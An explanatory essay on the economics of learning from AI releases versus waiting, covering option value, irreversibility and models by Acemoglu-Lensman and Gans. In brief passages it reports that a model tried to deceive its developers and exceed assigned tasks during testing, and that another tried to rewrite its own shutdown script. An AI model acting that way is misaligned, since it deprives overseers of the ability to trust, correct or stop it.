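# Learning by releasing AI or by waiting: iterative deployment as a source of information

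## The choice between acting to learn and waiting to learn

In iterative deployment, developers release a series of increasingly capable AI systems and use what people learn from each release to shape the next one. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether inside the company that built it, with a few selected customers or with the public. AI developers often defend the practice as the best way to find out what their systems do. Critics answer that a release can have effects that cannot be undone. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

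A developer or government with a system that may or may not cause serious harm can release it, release it in a limited way, or wait. Companies did all three in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Two days later, Google gave its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google opened the model to businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In November, OpenAI put a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, into its own products and offered it to outside developers (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

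### Information, options and steps that nobody can undo

To an economist, information has value only if it could change a later choice. Suppose a used car is priced at $8,000. It is worth $10,000 to a buyer if the gearbox is sound and $4,000 if it is failing, and the buyer puts the chance of a failing gearbox at one in five. Buying without an inspection gains the buyer $800 on average (0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 4,000). If a mechanic can tell for certain, the buyer can turn down a bad car, which raises the average gain to $1,600 (0.8 × 2,000), so the inspection is worth up to $800. If the price were $3,000, the buyer would take the car either way, and the same inspection would be worth nothing.

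A release works the same way. Suppose a company releases a chatbot to the public and discovers that it gives dangerous medical advice. The discovery has value if the company then repairs or withdraws the chatbot, or builds the next one differently, or if doctors start warning their patients. If everyone carries on as before, the public has run the risk without gaining anything from the discovery.

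Option value is the value of keeping a choice open in order to make it later with better information. A traveller has a $60 train ticket for Saturday and a 40% chance of having to work that day. If the railway offers, for a fee, to refund the ticket should she not travel, she can pay up to $24 (0.4 × 60) and still come out no worse on average. A developer that holds back a system likewise keeps the choice of never releasing it. The delay has a price too, since people go without whatever good the system would have done, so a positive option value does not by itself show that waiting is best. (Economists use a separate term, quasi-option value, for the value of information that arrives later, given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step.)

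Irreversibility is the degree to which an action is difficult or impossible to undo once it proves harmful. Someone who dislikes the new colour of a bedroom can repaint it in a weekend, but someone who regrets felling a two-hundred-year-old oak would have to wait two centuries for a replacement to grow. With AI, reversing a release does not necessarily reverse the harm it caused. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but that does not return money a thief has already used the model to steal. Information from an irreversible release can still be useful, because a developer that cannot recall one model can decide differently about the next, provided the two are similar enough for the lesson to apply.

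Learning by doing means gaining information about a technology's effects only by using it, and gaining more the more people use it. Nobody can tell in the shop whether a pair of walking boots will cause blisters on a twenty-mile walk. Walking one mile in them gives a hint and walking ten gives a good idea, but causes some blisters. The owner learns nothing more by leaving the boots in a cupboard for a month. Learning by waiting means gaining information as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. The forecast for a Saturday wedding improves between Monday and Friday whatever the couple do, so they should choose between the garden and the hall as late as they can.

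Laboratory work on AI fits somewhat awkwardly between acting to learn and waiting to learn. The economist Joshua Gans calls it "lab learning": learning about harm through research and testing, without adoption in the market. It counts as waiting because it requires time rather than use, but someone still has to run the tests. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore pairs delay with policies to ensure that the learning happens.

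A pilot, a release small enough to limit its harm and made mainly to learn, only partly resolves the dilemma. If a harm strikes each user independently with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a harm that strikes one user in a million, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A release to a million users has about a 63% chance, but the expected number of people harmed is then one. Pilots are therefore good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones, and they are even worse at finding effects that appear only when many people use a system, such as what happens to a profession when half its members use the same one.

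### The steps of deployment

How much anyone learns from a release, and how much it commits them to, depends on how widely the system is shared. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The order below has fewer levels of public release and adds levels within the company.

| Step | Who can observe the effects | Who can stop it |
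|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer's staff and any outside testers they invite | The developer |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Selected customers | The developer, through its records of use, and the customers themselves | The developer, or a government with a say over access |
| Public access through the developer's servers | The developer, through its records; users, researchers and journalists, through what they try and what goes wrong | The developer, or a government that can compel it |
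| Open weights | Anyone can study the model, but nobody sees all of its use | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Testing comes before deployment proper, so if a developer stops there, outsiders miss the model's benefits but lose nothing they already had. Testing can reveal enough to change a decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it.

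Internal use is easy to overlook because, from outside, the system appears not to have been released. Yet *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing such use, says the most advanced systems will do their first real work inside the companies that develop them. Outsiders learn little from this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public cannot reliably tell which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. The same paper describes systems that can rewrite code and start training runs that alter how later systems behave. Such a system's influence on its successor can remain even after the developer switches it off.

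When a developer releases a system only to selected customers, the system still runs on the developer's computers. Customers usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send it requests. The developer can then update or retire every running instance with little disruption, and a flaw may do less harm than after a wider release, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) notes. Governments have begun to take part at this step. In June 2026 OpenAI first shared its model GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

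Public access keeps the same technical controls but admits more users. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it, people use a model through an interface that lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for misuse and revoke access. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced the developer Anthropic to suspend two models already open to the public, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

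When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, more people can take the model apart and study it. But the developer gives up records of how it is used, and fewer people can tell what it is being used for. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster explained in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The developer cannot revoke the release. Researchers have ways of tracing copies, for instance by hiding a watermark in the weights, but a user can defeat them with some effort, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

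When a developer publishes a model's weights, the safety filters that it runs on its own servers are not included. In a test by the evaluator Concordia AI, a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. Before publishing weights, the company tests the model without the filters and compares it with the strongest model that people can already download. A weaker model can be released under standard procedures, which makes sense because, although the release can't be undone, it adds little to what is already available. For models at the global frontier in an area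 of risk such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek requires documented evidence of a safety margin, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### Two positions and three questions

People who favour acting to learn argue that laboratory testing is limited, because many harms depend on what millions of users do with a system and no test team can reproduce that. They think it is better to meet those harms early, while systems are weaker and the stakes are lower, than to build in private and then face what OpenAI in 2023 called a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Gans's model implies that if information comes only from use, even a planner who expects some harm may do better by adopting sooner.

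People who favour waiting doubt that society has to run the risk to understand it. Research continues without a release, and by waiting, society keeps a choice it might otherwise lose. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), conclude that when society can learn about risks over time, it should adopt a new technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. The signatories of a 2023 open letter, which Gans quotes, went further. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time writing shared safety protocols with outside experts.

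Both camps can therefore recommend a gradual approach, but they disagree about the purpose of the early steps. The first camp sees a small release as the source of knowledge, while the second sees it as an exposure to keep small until knowledge comes from elsewhere. Which camp is right depends on the answers to three questions, and these may differ between systems, or even between two harms of the same system.

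1. **Does the information come only from use?** A laboratory can check whether a model writes working attack code. It has a much harder time finding out how schoolchildren will change their habits after two years with a tutor that never tires. Where tests and research can supply the answer, releasing a system in order to get it is a needless risk. Where they cannot, delay buys nothing but delay.

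2. **Can anyone undo the step?** If a developer can withdraw a system quickly, and the harm done in the meantime is small or repairable, then an early release costs little even when it goes badly. The hard case is a harm that shows itself only in use, from a release that nobody can recall. There the first question favours acting and the second favours waiting, and the decision rests on how likely and how large the harm is.

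3. **Will anyone act on what they learn?** Whoever notices a problem needs the power to do something about it, or a way to reach someone who has that power. During internal use the developer has both the knowledge and the switch, but also a stake in carrying on. After an open-weight release a stranger may find a grave flaw that no one can now withdraw, though others can still respond, as when a bank repairs the weakness in its software that the model has learned to exploit.

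## Economic models in which information arrives with time

Economists first worked out the case for waiting by studying wild land. Suppose a government can mine a valley or leave it as it is. It knows roughly what the mine would earn, but not what the valley will turn out to be worth if left alone, perhaps because nobody has yet screened its plants for medicines. Mining the valley can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this uncertainty can lower the net benefit of going ahead. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry found that a planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average makes irreversible choices too often.

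Both results come from the prospect of knowing more later, not from a dislike of risk. They hold even for a risk-neutral planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes and values $50 the same as an even chance of $100.

### A valley, a mine and two periods

Suppose the mine would earn $32 million in the first period and $50 million in the second. The wild valley is worth $20 million in the first period and, with even odds, either $80 million or $10 million in the second. The planner learns which just before the second period begins. Ignoring discounting, the planner has four plans to compare.

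| Plan | First period | Second period (average) | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine now | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| Never mine | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Wait, then choose without any news | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Wait, then choose after learning the valley's worth | 20 | 65 | 85 |

A planner who thinks the choice is now or never compares 82 with 65 and starts digging. A planner who knows that the mine can wait but expects no news also digs, since 82 beats 70. A planner who expects news does better to wait. If the valley proves valuable, it stays wild and yields 80, and if it does not, the mine yields 50, for an average of 65.

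Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 85 − 70 = 15. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) derives the same number from the expected regret of a planner who mines now. The planner regrets mining only if the valley proves valuable, which has a probability of one half, and the loss is then 80 − 50 = 30, so the expected regret is 15. Mining now would therefore have to bring in at least 15 more than preservation in the first period, but it brings in only 12 more.

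The result depends on both irreversibility and learning. If the planner could restore the valley after a period of mining, mining first would be worth 32 + 65 = 97, and there would be no reason to wait. As in the used-car example, information that could not change the choice is worth nothing. Graham-Tomasi (1993) adds in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of information favours caution only if some of the possible messages would make the planner regret an early start and others would not.

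### Two things called option value

Finance has its own concept of option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for companies deciding when to invest. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that it differs from quasi-option value, although people often treat the two as the same. Both can be calculated for the valley.

Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the planner waits, which here is 15. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain from having the option to wait, given that information will arrive. The planner can get at most 85 with that option and 82 if the choice is now or never, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 3.

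The two numbers call for different decision rules. If the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, the planner should wait. Quasi-option value has to be compared with the project's ordinary net present value, the gain from mining now rather than never, which is 82 − 65 = 17. Since the quasi-option value is only 15, a planner who stops at that comparison will wrongly mine now. The comparison leaves out what Traeger calls the simple option value. Even if no news arrives, a planner who waits can still open the mine later, and that is worth 70 − 65 = 5. Together the two option values come to 20, which exceeds 17, so the planner should wait. This mistake is easy to make about any delayed project, because postponing a project looks the same in the accounts as never doing it.

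### How general the case for waiting is

In the valley example, the planner had to develop all of the land or none of it. Graham-Tomasi proves that when partial development is possible and each further hectare brings a smaller benefit, a planner who expects to learn develops less at first. This result can fail in more general settings. Flexibility makes information more useful but also has a cost, and Graham-Tomasi notes that the benefit is not guaranteed to outweigh the cost. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Ordinary people seem to grasp the basic logic. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave subjects portfolio and investment choices, and the findings strongly supported Henry's result.

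It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, reports only a handful of attempts to measure it. In a study of Costa Rican forests, the value of learning justified keeping more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 respondents priced committing now, instead of a year later with better information, at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

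The same chapter raises a complication that does not appear in the valley example. A government that delays controls on global warming avoids sinking money into measures it may not need, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. Waiting therefore keeps options open only when conditions stay the same during the delay.

### A technology that spreads through many sectors

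*Regulating Transformative Technologies* applies this reasoning to AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman replace the single valley with an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. Both technologies improve every year, but the new one improves faster. Nobody knows at the outset whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a "disaster". Their examples of disasters include disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production.

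If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage. The damage varies by sector and grows with the technology's power, since an AI that writes better also writes better propaganda. Sectors then go back to the old technology if they can, but each has some chance of being stuck with the new one. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

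The planner starts with a prior probability of disaster and revises it as time passes. Write *μ* for the current probability and *λ* for the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming at all. While nothing happens,

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

This is Bayes' rule in continuous time. A dangerous technology would go *t* years without incident with probability exp(−*λt*), and a safe one always would, so each year without incident makes it more likely that the technology is safe. If the prior probability of danger is 20% and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause an incident (*λ* = 0.05), the probability of danger falls to about 13% after ten years without incident, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

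A sector should switch when the gain from switching exceeds the expected loss:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μλ* is the planner's current estimate of the chance of a disaster per year, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck. Their product is the yearly risk that a disaster happens and the sector is stuck.

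The square brackets contain the loss from being caught, which has two parts. The sector permanently loses the output it would have had from the old technology. It also keeps producing with the new technology, doing damage *δ*, which Acemoglu and Lensman initially assume is at least as large as the new technology's output. The divisions convert endless streams into present values. At a discount rate *ρ*, a stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate *g* is worth 1/(*ρ* − *g*) today.

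### Forty years, or almost sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman assign values to their model's parameters to see how slow the best path might be. The old technology improves by 2% a year, in line with growth in rich countries. The new one improves by 2.6% in a slower case and 3.8% in a faster one, based on a consultancy's forecast of what AI and other automation might add to growth. The discount rate is 4%. The 20% prior is double the median answer of about 10% in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, because they want to include lesser misuses. The other values are assumptions: a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors are stuck, and damages range across sectors from one to five times output. The two technologies start out equally good.

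In the slower case, consider a sector with damages of twice its output. If the old technology's output is set at 100, the new technology would produce 112.7 in year 20, a gain of 12.7. The yearly risk of being caught is only 0.21%, but being caught would cost about 13,050, so the expected loss is 27.5 and the sector should wait. By year 30 the gain has grown to 19.7 and the expected loss has shrunk to 17.9. The sector should have switched about a year earlier.

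Sectors go in order of their damages, from smallest to largest. Repeating the calculation for every sector gives the best path for the whole economy, as long as no disaster occurs.

| Year | Probability of disaster | Sectors using the new technology, slower growth | Sectors using it, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
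| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption comes in about year 43 in the slower case and year 59 in the faster, which agrees with the "about 40" and "almost 60" years in the published article of September 2024. The July 2023 working paper of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* has the same parameters and two figures, but the published version corrects the direction of an inequality in the condition for adoption to speed up.

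Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because the damage a sector can risk depends on the proportional fall in the probability of disaster. Between years 30 and 40 of the slower case, that probability falls by only two percentage points, but this is more than a third of its year-30 level, and the largest acceptable damage rises from 2.2 to 4.1 times output.

### Why a better technology can deserve a longer wait

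Counterintuitively, a planner takes longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. This is partly because the harm it can do also grows, and partly because of discounting. When the benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, nearly all of their value lies in the far future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. Meanwhile, losses keep growing in a sector stuck with a harmful technology.

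The effect is strong in the sector with damages of twice its output. In year 30 of the faster case, switching would raise its output from 100 to 171.6. But each unit of yearly harm has a present value of 500 (1/0.002), compared with 71 (1/0.014) in the slower case. The loss from being stuck is therefore about 90,800, and the expected loss is 120, which exceeds the gain of 71.6. The sector should wait until about year 38, nine years longer than with the weaker technology.

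The theorem behind this is more modest than the headline, because it shows that faster growth reduces adoption only after some date and can increase it before then. In the calibration, the first sectors switch in about year 9 with faster growth and year 18 with slower growth, and adoption in the slower case overtakes only around year 22.

The order of the finishing dates is also sensitive to the discount rate. In the faster case, growth is 3.8% and the discount rate is 4%, which puts the economy very close to the point where the present values become infinite. If the discount rate is 5% and nothing else changes, full adoption comes in about year 36 with slower growth and year 32 with faster growth, so the better technology is fully adopted first. Both dates are still decades away, so this change weakens the case for going gradually much less than it weakens the paradox.

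The result also depends on large damages. If the harm is smaller than the output, a stuck sector still produces net value, and faster growth improves its position. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth then speeds up adoption in those sectors, although gradual adoption remains best. They add that even a small chance of large damages calls for a longer delay, whatever the average damage. They acknowledge that little is known about the true parameters, and they note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption could become the right policy.

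### Holding back the most dangerous uses

Private firms would adopt sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this completely, but a government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set it. A single tax on all sectors requires less knowledge. It slows all firms down but can't change which ones adopt first, and those are the firms that would suffer least themselves. For example, AI-made disinformation might be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform.

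Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the damage to society would fall below some threshold may use the new technology freely. The government bars the others until a set date. If no disaster has happened by then, the technology looks safer. They prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox of this kind always does better than leaving firms alone. Regulators still have to find the right threshold and date, which requires at least a rough idea of where the damage would be worst. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to expect this and point to the proposal for the EU's AI Act, which already treated uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk.

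The name "sandbox" is a little misleading, because it usually means a supervised trial in which a regulator lets firms try something to see what happens. In this model, the government learns nothing about the forbidden sectors from the permitted ones. The permitted sectors use the technology because it is worth using there, and information about its dangers arrives at times that do not depend on its use.

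### Learning that does not depend on use

The whole result depends on that schedule. The disaster arrives at the same rate *λ* whether every sector uses the new technology or none does, so the planner learns just as fast without using it. In the slower case, no sector switches until about year 18. By then the planner has lowered the estimated probability of disaster from 20% to 9%, even though nobody has used the technology. A disaster during those years would have revealed the danger without hurting anyone, which makes waiting very attractive in this model.

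Acemoglu and Lensman say they made the assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for harms that a laboratory can test, but much less so for mass unemployment or language models' effects on pupils, both among their own examples. They leave some questions for later work, including what happens if early adoption helps society learn, in which case a planner might want to adopt the technology in a few sectors as an experiment. They also acknowledge that early adoption might add to the risk.

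The older models have the same gap. In the valley example, the information arrived whether or not anyone mined. Graham-Tomasi credits two other economists, Miller and Lad, with pointing out that how much a planner learns may depend on the development itself. For example, somebody has to drill in a wilderness to find out how much oil lies under it. That undermines the standard result. Sometimes learning depends on preservation instead, as when scientists can study a forest only while it is standing, and this strengthens the result. If the planner could learn nothing about the valley without mining it, waiting would be worth 70 instead of 85, and the planner would go ahead with the mine, which is worth 82. Gans's model of AI adoption starts from that case.

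## Economic models in which information comes only from use

Two papers in successive issues of an environmental economics journal challenged the standard case for waiting. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, independently pointed out that developing land can produce the information a planner is waiting for.

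Anthony Fisher, who had written the 1974 paper with Arrow, replied with Michael Hanemann in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1987). They called learning "independent" if it arrives whatever happens to the land and "dependent" if it comes from the development itself. They conceded that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. They said that how much this matters is an empirical question, which depends on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development is needed to get it.

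On the first question, they accepted that oil exploration fits this description but thought such cases unusual, because the main uncertainty is normally about the value of what development would destroy, and research can settle that. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives the example of a perennial wild relative of corn that a deliberate search found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. If someone had already planted a modern hybrid there, the plant would have been lost. In a partly hypothetical calculation, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. The prospect of learning more was still worth $328 million, so developing at once was worthwhile only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that amount.

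The valley from the previous section can illustrate the second question, how much development it takes. Mining all of it at once was worth $82 million, and waiting for news that arrived by itself was worth $85 million. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything. Suppose that a pit on 5% of the land is enough to show what the valley is worth. That 5% earns the same per acre as if the whole valley were mined at once, and the other 95% earns the same as if the news had arrived by itself, so the plan is worth $84.85 million (0.05 × 82 + 0.95 × 85). The planner should dig, but only the smallest pit that reveals the valley's value.

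Fisher and Hanemann used the term "information production function" for the relationship between the amount of development and the amount learned. Most of the disagreement about learning from use is about the shape of this function.

### Testing part of the valley

In Attanasi and Montesano's model (2010, *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*), the chance of learning rises in proportion to the share of land developed, a more gradual relationship than in Freeman's model. Research may also supply the answer without any development. They use the term "testing value" for the value that learning from development adds to learning from research.

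Suppose research has a 60% chance of establishing the valley's worth before the second period. Mining the whole valley would raise that chance by 30 percentage points, and mining half of it by 15. If the planner considers only research, waiting is worth $79 million (20 + 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50), less than the $82 million from mining the whole valley, so the planner mines it all. If the planner also considers what mining would reveal, the best plan is to mine five-sixths of the valley and keep the rest, which is worth slightly over $82 million.

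Being able to learn by digging gives the planner an extra reason to dig, yet it saves part of the valley, because what the planner learns has value only if there is land left to use it on. The effect is stronger when research is more likely to succeed. If its chance of success is 70% instead of 60%, the planner keeps a third of the valley. Being able to learn by digging can also lead to more mining. If the mine earned only $26 million in the first period, a planner relying on research would keep the whole valley, while one who could also learn by digging would mine a sixth of it.

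In many real decisions, information comes both from research and from use. *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2011) describes a plan to build a holiday village in an unspoilt landscape. Researchers can ask residents how much they value the land and tourists what they like, but the bigger the village, the sooner everyone learns these things.

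### Building early in case a technology is needed

An early start can pay even when it reveals nothing. Meunier and Finon (2012), in *Option value of low carbon technologies policies*, study a government that is deciding whether to build low-carbon power plants before it knows the future price of carbon emissions. Building some now makes later ones cheaper. (Economists call this learning by doing too, but it is a fall in cost, and the news about the carbon price comes from outside.)

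Suppose a conventional plant will cost either $60 million or $120 million, with even odds, depending on the carbon price. A low-carbon plant will cost $110 million, or $95 million if the government has already built a few. If the government plans around the average conventional cost of $90 million, it will conclude that it will never want low-carbon plants and build none. But if it expects to learn the carbon price before choosing, it knows that it will want them half the time. Building a few early then has a one-half chance of saving $15 million on each later plant, so it is worth up to $7.5 million per later plant.

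If the carbon price is likely to be high, expecting news has the opposite effect. The government, which would otherwise build many low-carbon plants, builds fewer because it may turn out not to need them. Meunier and Finon conclude that a government that expects information should start earlier and on a smaller scale. They also warn against starting too small, since the first plants are a pure loss until the technology becomes competitive. Gans's model of AI has a similar threshold.

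### Gans's model with adoption that can be reversed

Gans considers a planner who chooses how widely an economy adopts AI in each of two periods. The share adopted in the first period is *x*. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful system. The planner's prior probability of harm is *μ*, and a benefit in the second period counts *δ* times as much as one in the first.

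The key assumption is about detection. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*. With no adoption there is no chance of finding out, and with full adoption the planner is certain to. If nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of harm of

*μ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *μx*)

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. Values below are multiples of the benefit from one period of full adoption. If the planner could learn nothing, full adoption would be worth 1 − 4*μ* per period, so it would be worthwhile only if *μ* were below 0.25. Gans calls a planner optimistic if *μ* is below this level and pessimistic if it is above.

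Now let the planner learn from use and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. At *μ* = 0.3, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But by the second period the planner knows the answer. There is a 70% chance that AI is harmless, in which case it goes on producing a benefit of 1, worth 0.63 after discounting. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and gets zero. The total is 0.43, so a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period should still adopt it everywhere. In general, full adoption pays if

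*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* ≥ 0, or *μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

which here is about 0.39. The January 2024 draft of the paper has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would put the cut-off at 0.61. That must be a slip, because at *μ* = 0.5 the draft's own payoffs give full adoption an expected loss of 0.55.

With this detection rule, the planner does better to adopt AI everywhere than to try it in a few places first, because a small release risks harm and teaches too little. At *μ* = 0.3, adoption in a tenth of the economy has an expected loss of 0.02. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm falls only to about 0.28, which is still too high for the planner to continue, so the trial brings no benefit. A release has to cover 22% of the economy before a good outcome can change the decision, and about 30% before the information makes up for the expected loss. Beyond that, each further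 increase in coverage adds value.

### When adoption is permanent

In the second version of the model, the planner can expand adoption later but can never reduce it. If AI proves harmful, the share already adopted goes on doing damage. As long as good news would lead to full adoption in the second period, a first-period share of *x* is worth

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

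The first term is the value of adopting *x* now and everything later, without learning anything. The second is the value of the information. With probability *μx*, AI is harmful and the planner finds out, and can then keep it out of the remaining share, 1 − *x*. The information is therefore worth nothing if *x* is 0, because the planner learns nothing, and nothing if *x* is 1, because there is no decision left to make. It is worth most at one half. The best share overall is

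*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*)/[2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)]

capped at 1. An optimistic planner goes beyond one half and a pessimistic one stops short of it. At *μ* = 0.2 the best share is about 0.69, where a planner who could not learn would adopt fully. At *μ* = 0.27 it is about 0.45, where a planner who could not learn would not adopt at all.

When *μ* rises further, to about 0.286, the whole plan becomes worth less than never adopting, and the best share drops abruptly from 0.41 to zero. The draft's formulas for this version also do not match its payoffs. They give a share of 0.94 at *μ* = 0.2, and they put the upper cut-off at about 0.329 because they omit the comparison with not adopting.

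So learning can justify starting even permanent adoption, but only if the planner is slightly pessimistic. In this example, the range of pessimism is 0.25 to 0.286, or 0.25 to 0.39 if the planner can withdraw the technology.

### Use or the laboratory

Gans compares learning from use with lab learning, in which researchers detect harm with a fixed probability, much as in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The table shows how, according to Gans, each kind of learning changes first-period adoption compared with no learning. The last two columns give the best share for the example, assuming a lab with a 50% chance of detecting harm.

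| Source of information | Can the planner reverse adoption? | Gans's verdict | Best share at *μ* = 0.2 | Best share at *μ* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | (baseline) | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | Accelerate | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic | 69% | 45% |
| Laboratory | Yes | Same | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | No | Delay if optimistic, same if pessimistic | 0% | 0% |

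"Accelerate" here means that learning increases the gain from a little more adoption. This increase makes no visible difference to an optimistic planner who can reverse the decision, since that planner already adopts fully. The contrast is sharpest between the two irreversible cases, where at *μ* = 0.2 a planner who learns from use adopts in more than two-thirds of the economy, while one with a fairly good laboratory waits.

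The verdicts treat the two sources separately, but a planner usually has both. Suppose at *μ* = 0.3 that the laboratory and the market each have a chance of exposing a harmful system, and that adoption is reversible. Full adoption is still worth 0.43, because it reveals everything with or without a laboratory. Waiting is worth more than that if the laboratory has at least a 75% chance of detecting harm. A government can therefore prefer to wait even if it would learn more from use, provided the laboratory is good enough. If the laboratory is poor, a pause achieves little. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, defends a pause only if people can use the time to learn about the harms, or are very worried about them.

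Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when their conditions resemble those in the real world, as with drugs and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. The results can then lead to rejecting a useful system or approving a harmful one. A short trial in schools might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages pupils, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A trial of a social media algorithm might show no problems, but miss harms that appear only once everyone is using it.

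### Reducing harm as a substitute for learning

A government can also prepare for harm without knowing whether it will come, for example by strengthening cybersecurity, or by improving social security and education for people whose jobs AI may replace. Gans suggests an archive of documents with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people can later recognise AI-made forgeries of the historical record. Such measures lower *d* and make it less important to find out whether AI is harmful. Gans concludes that they can substitute for learning by use.

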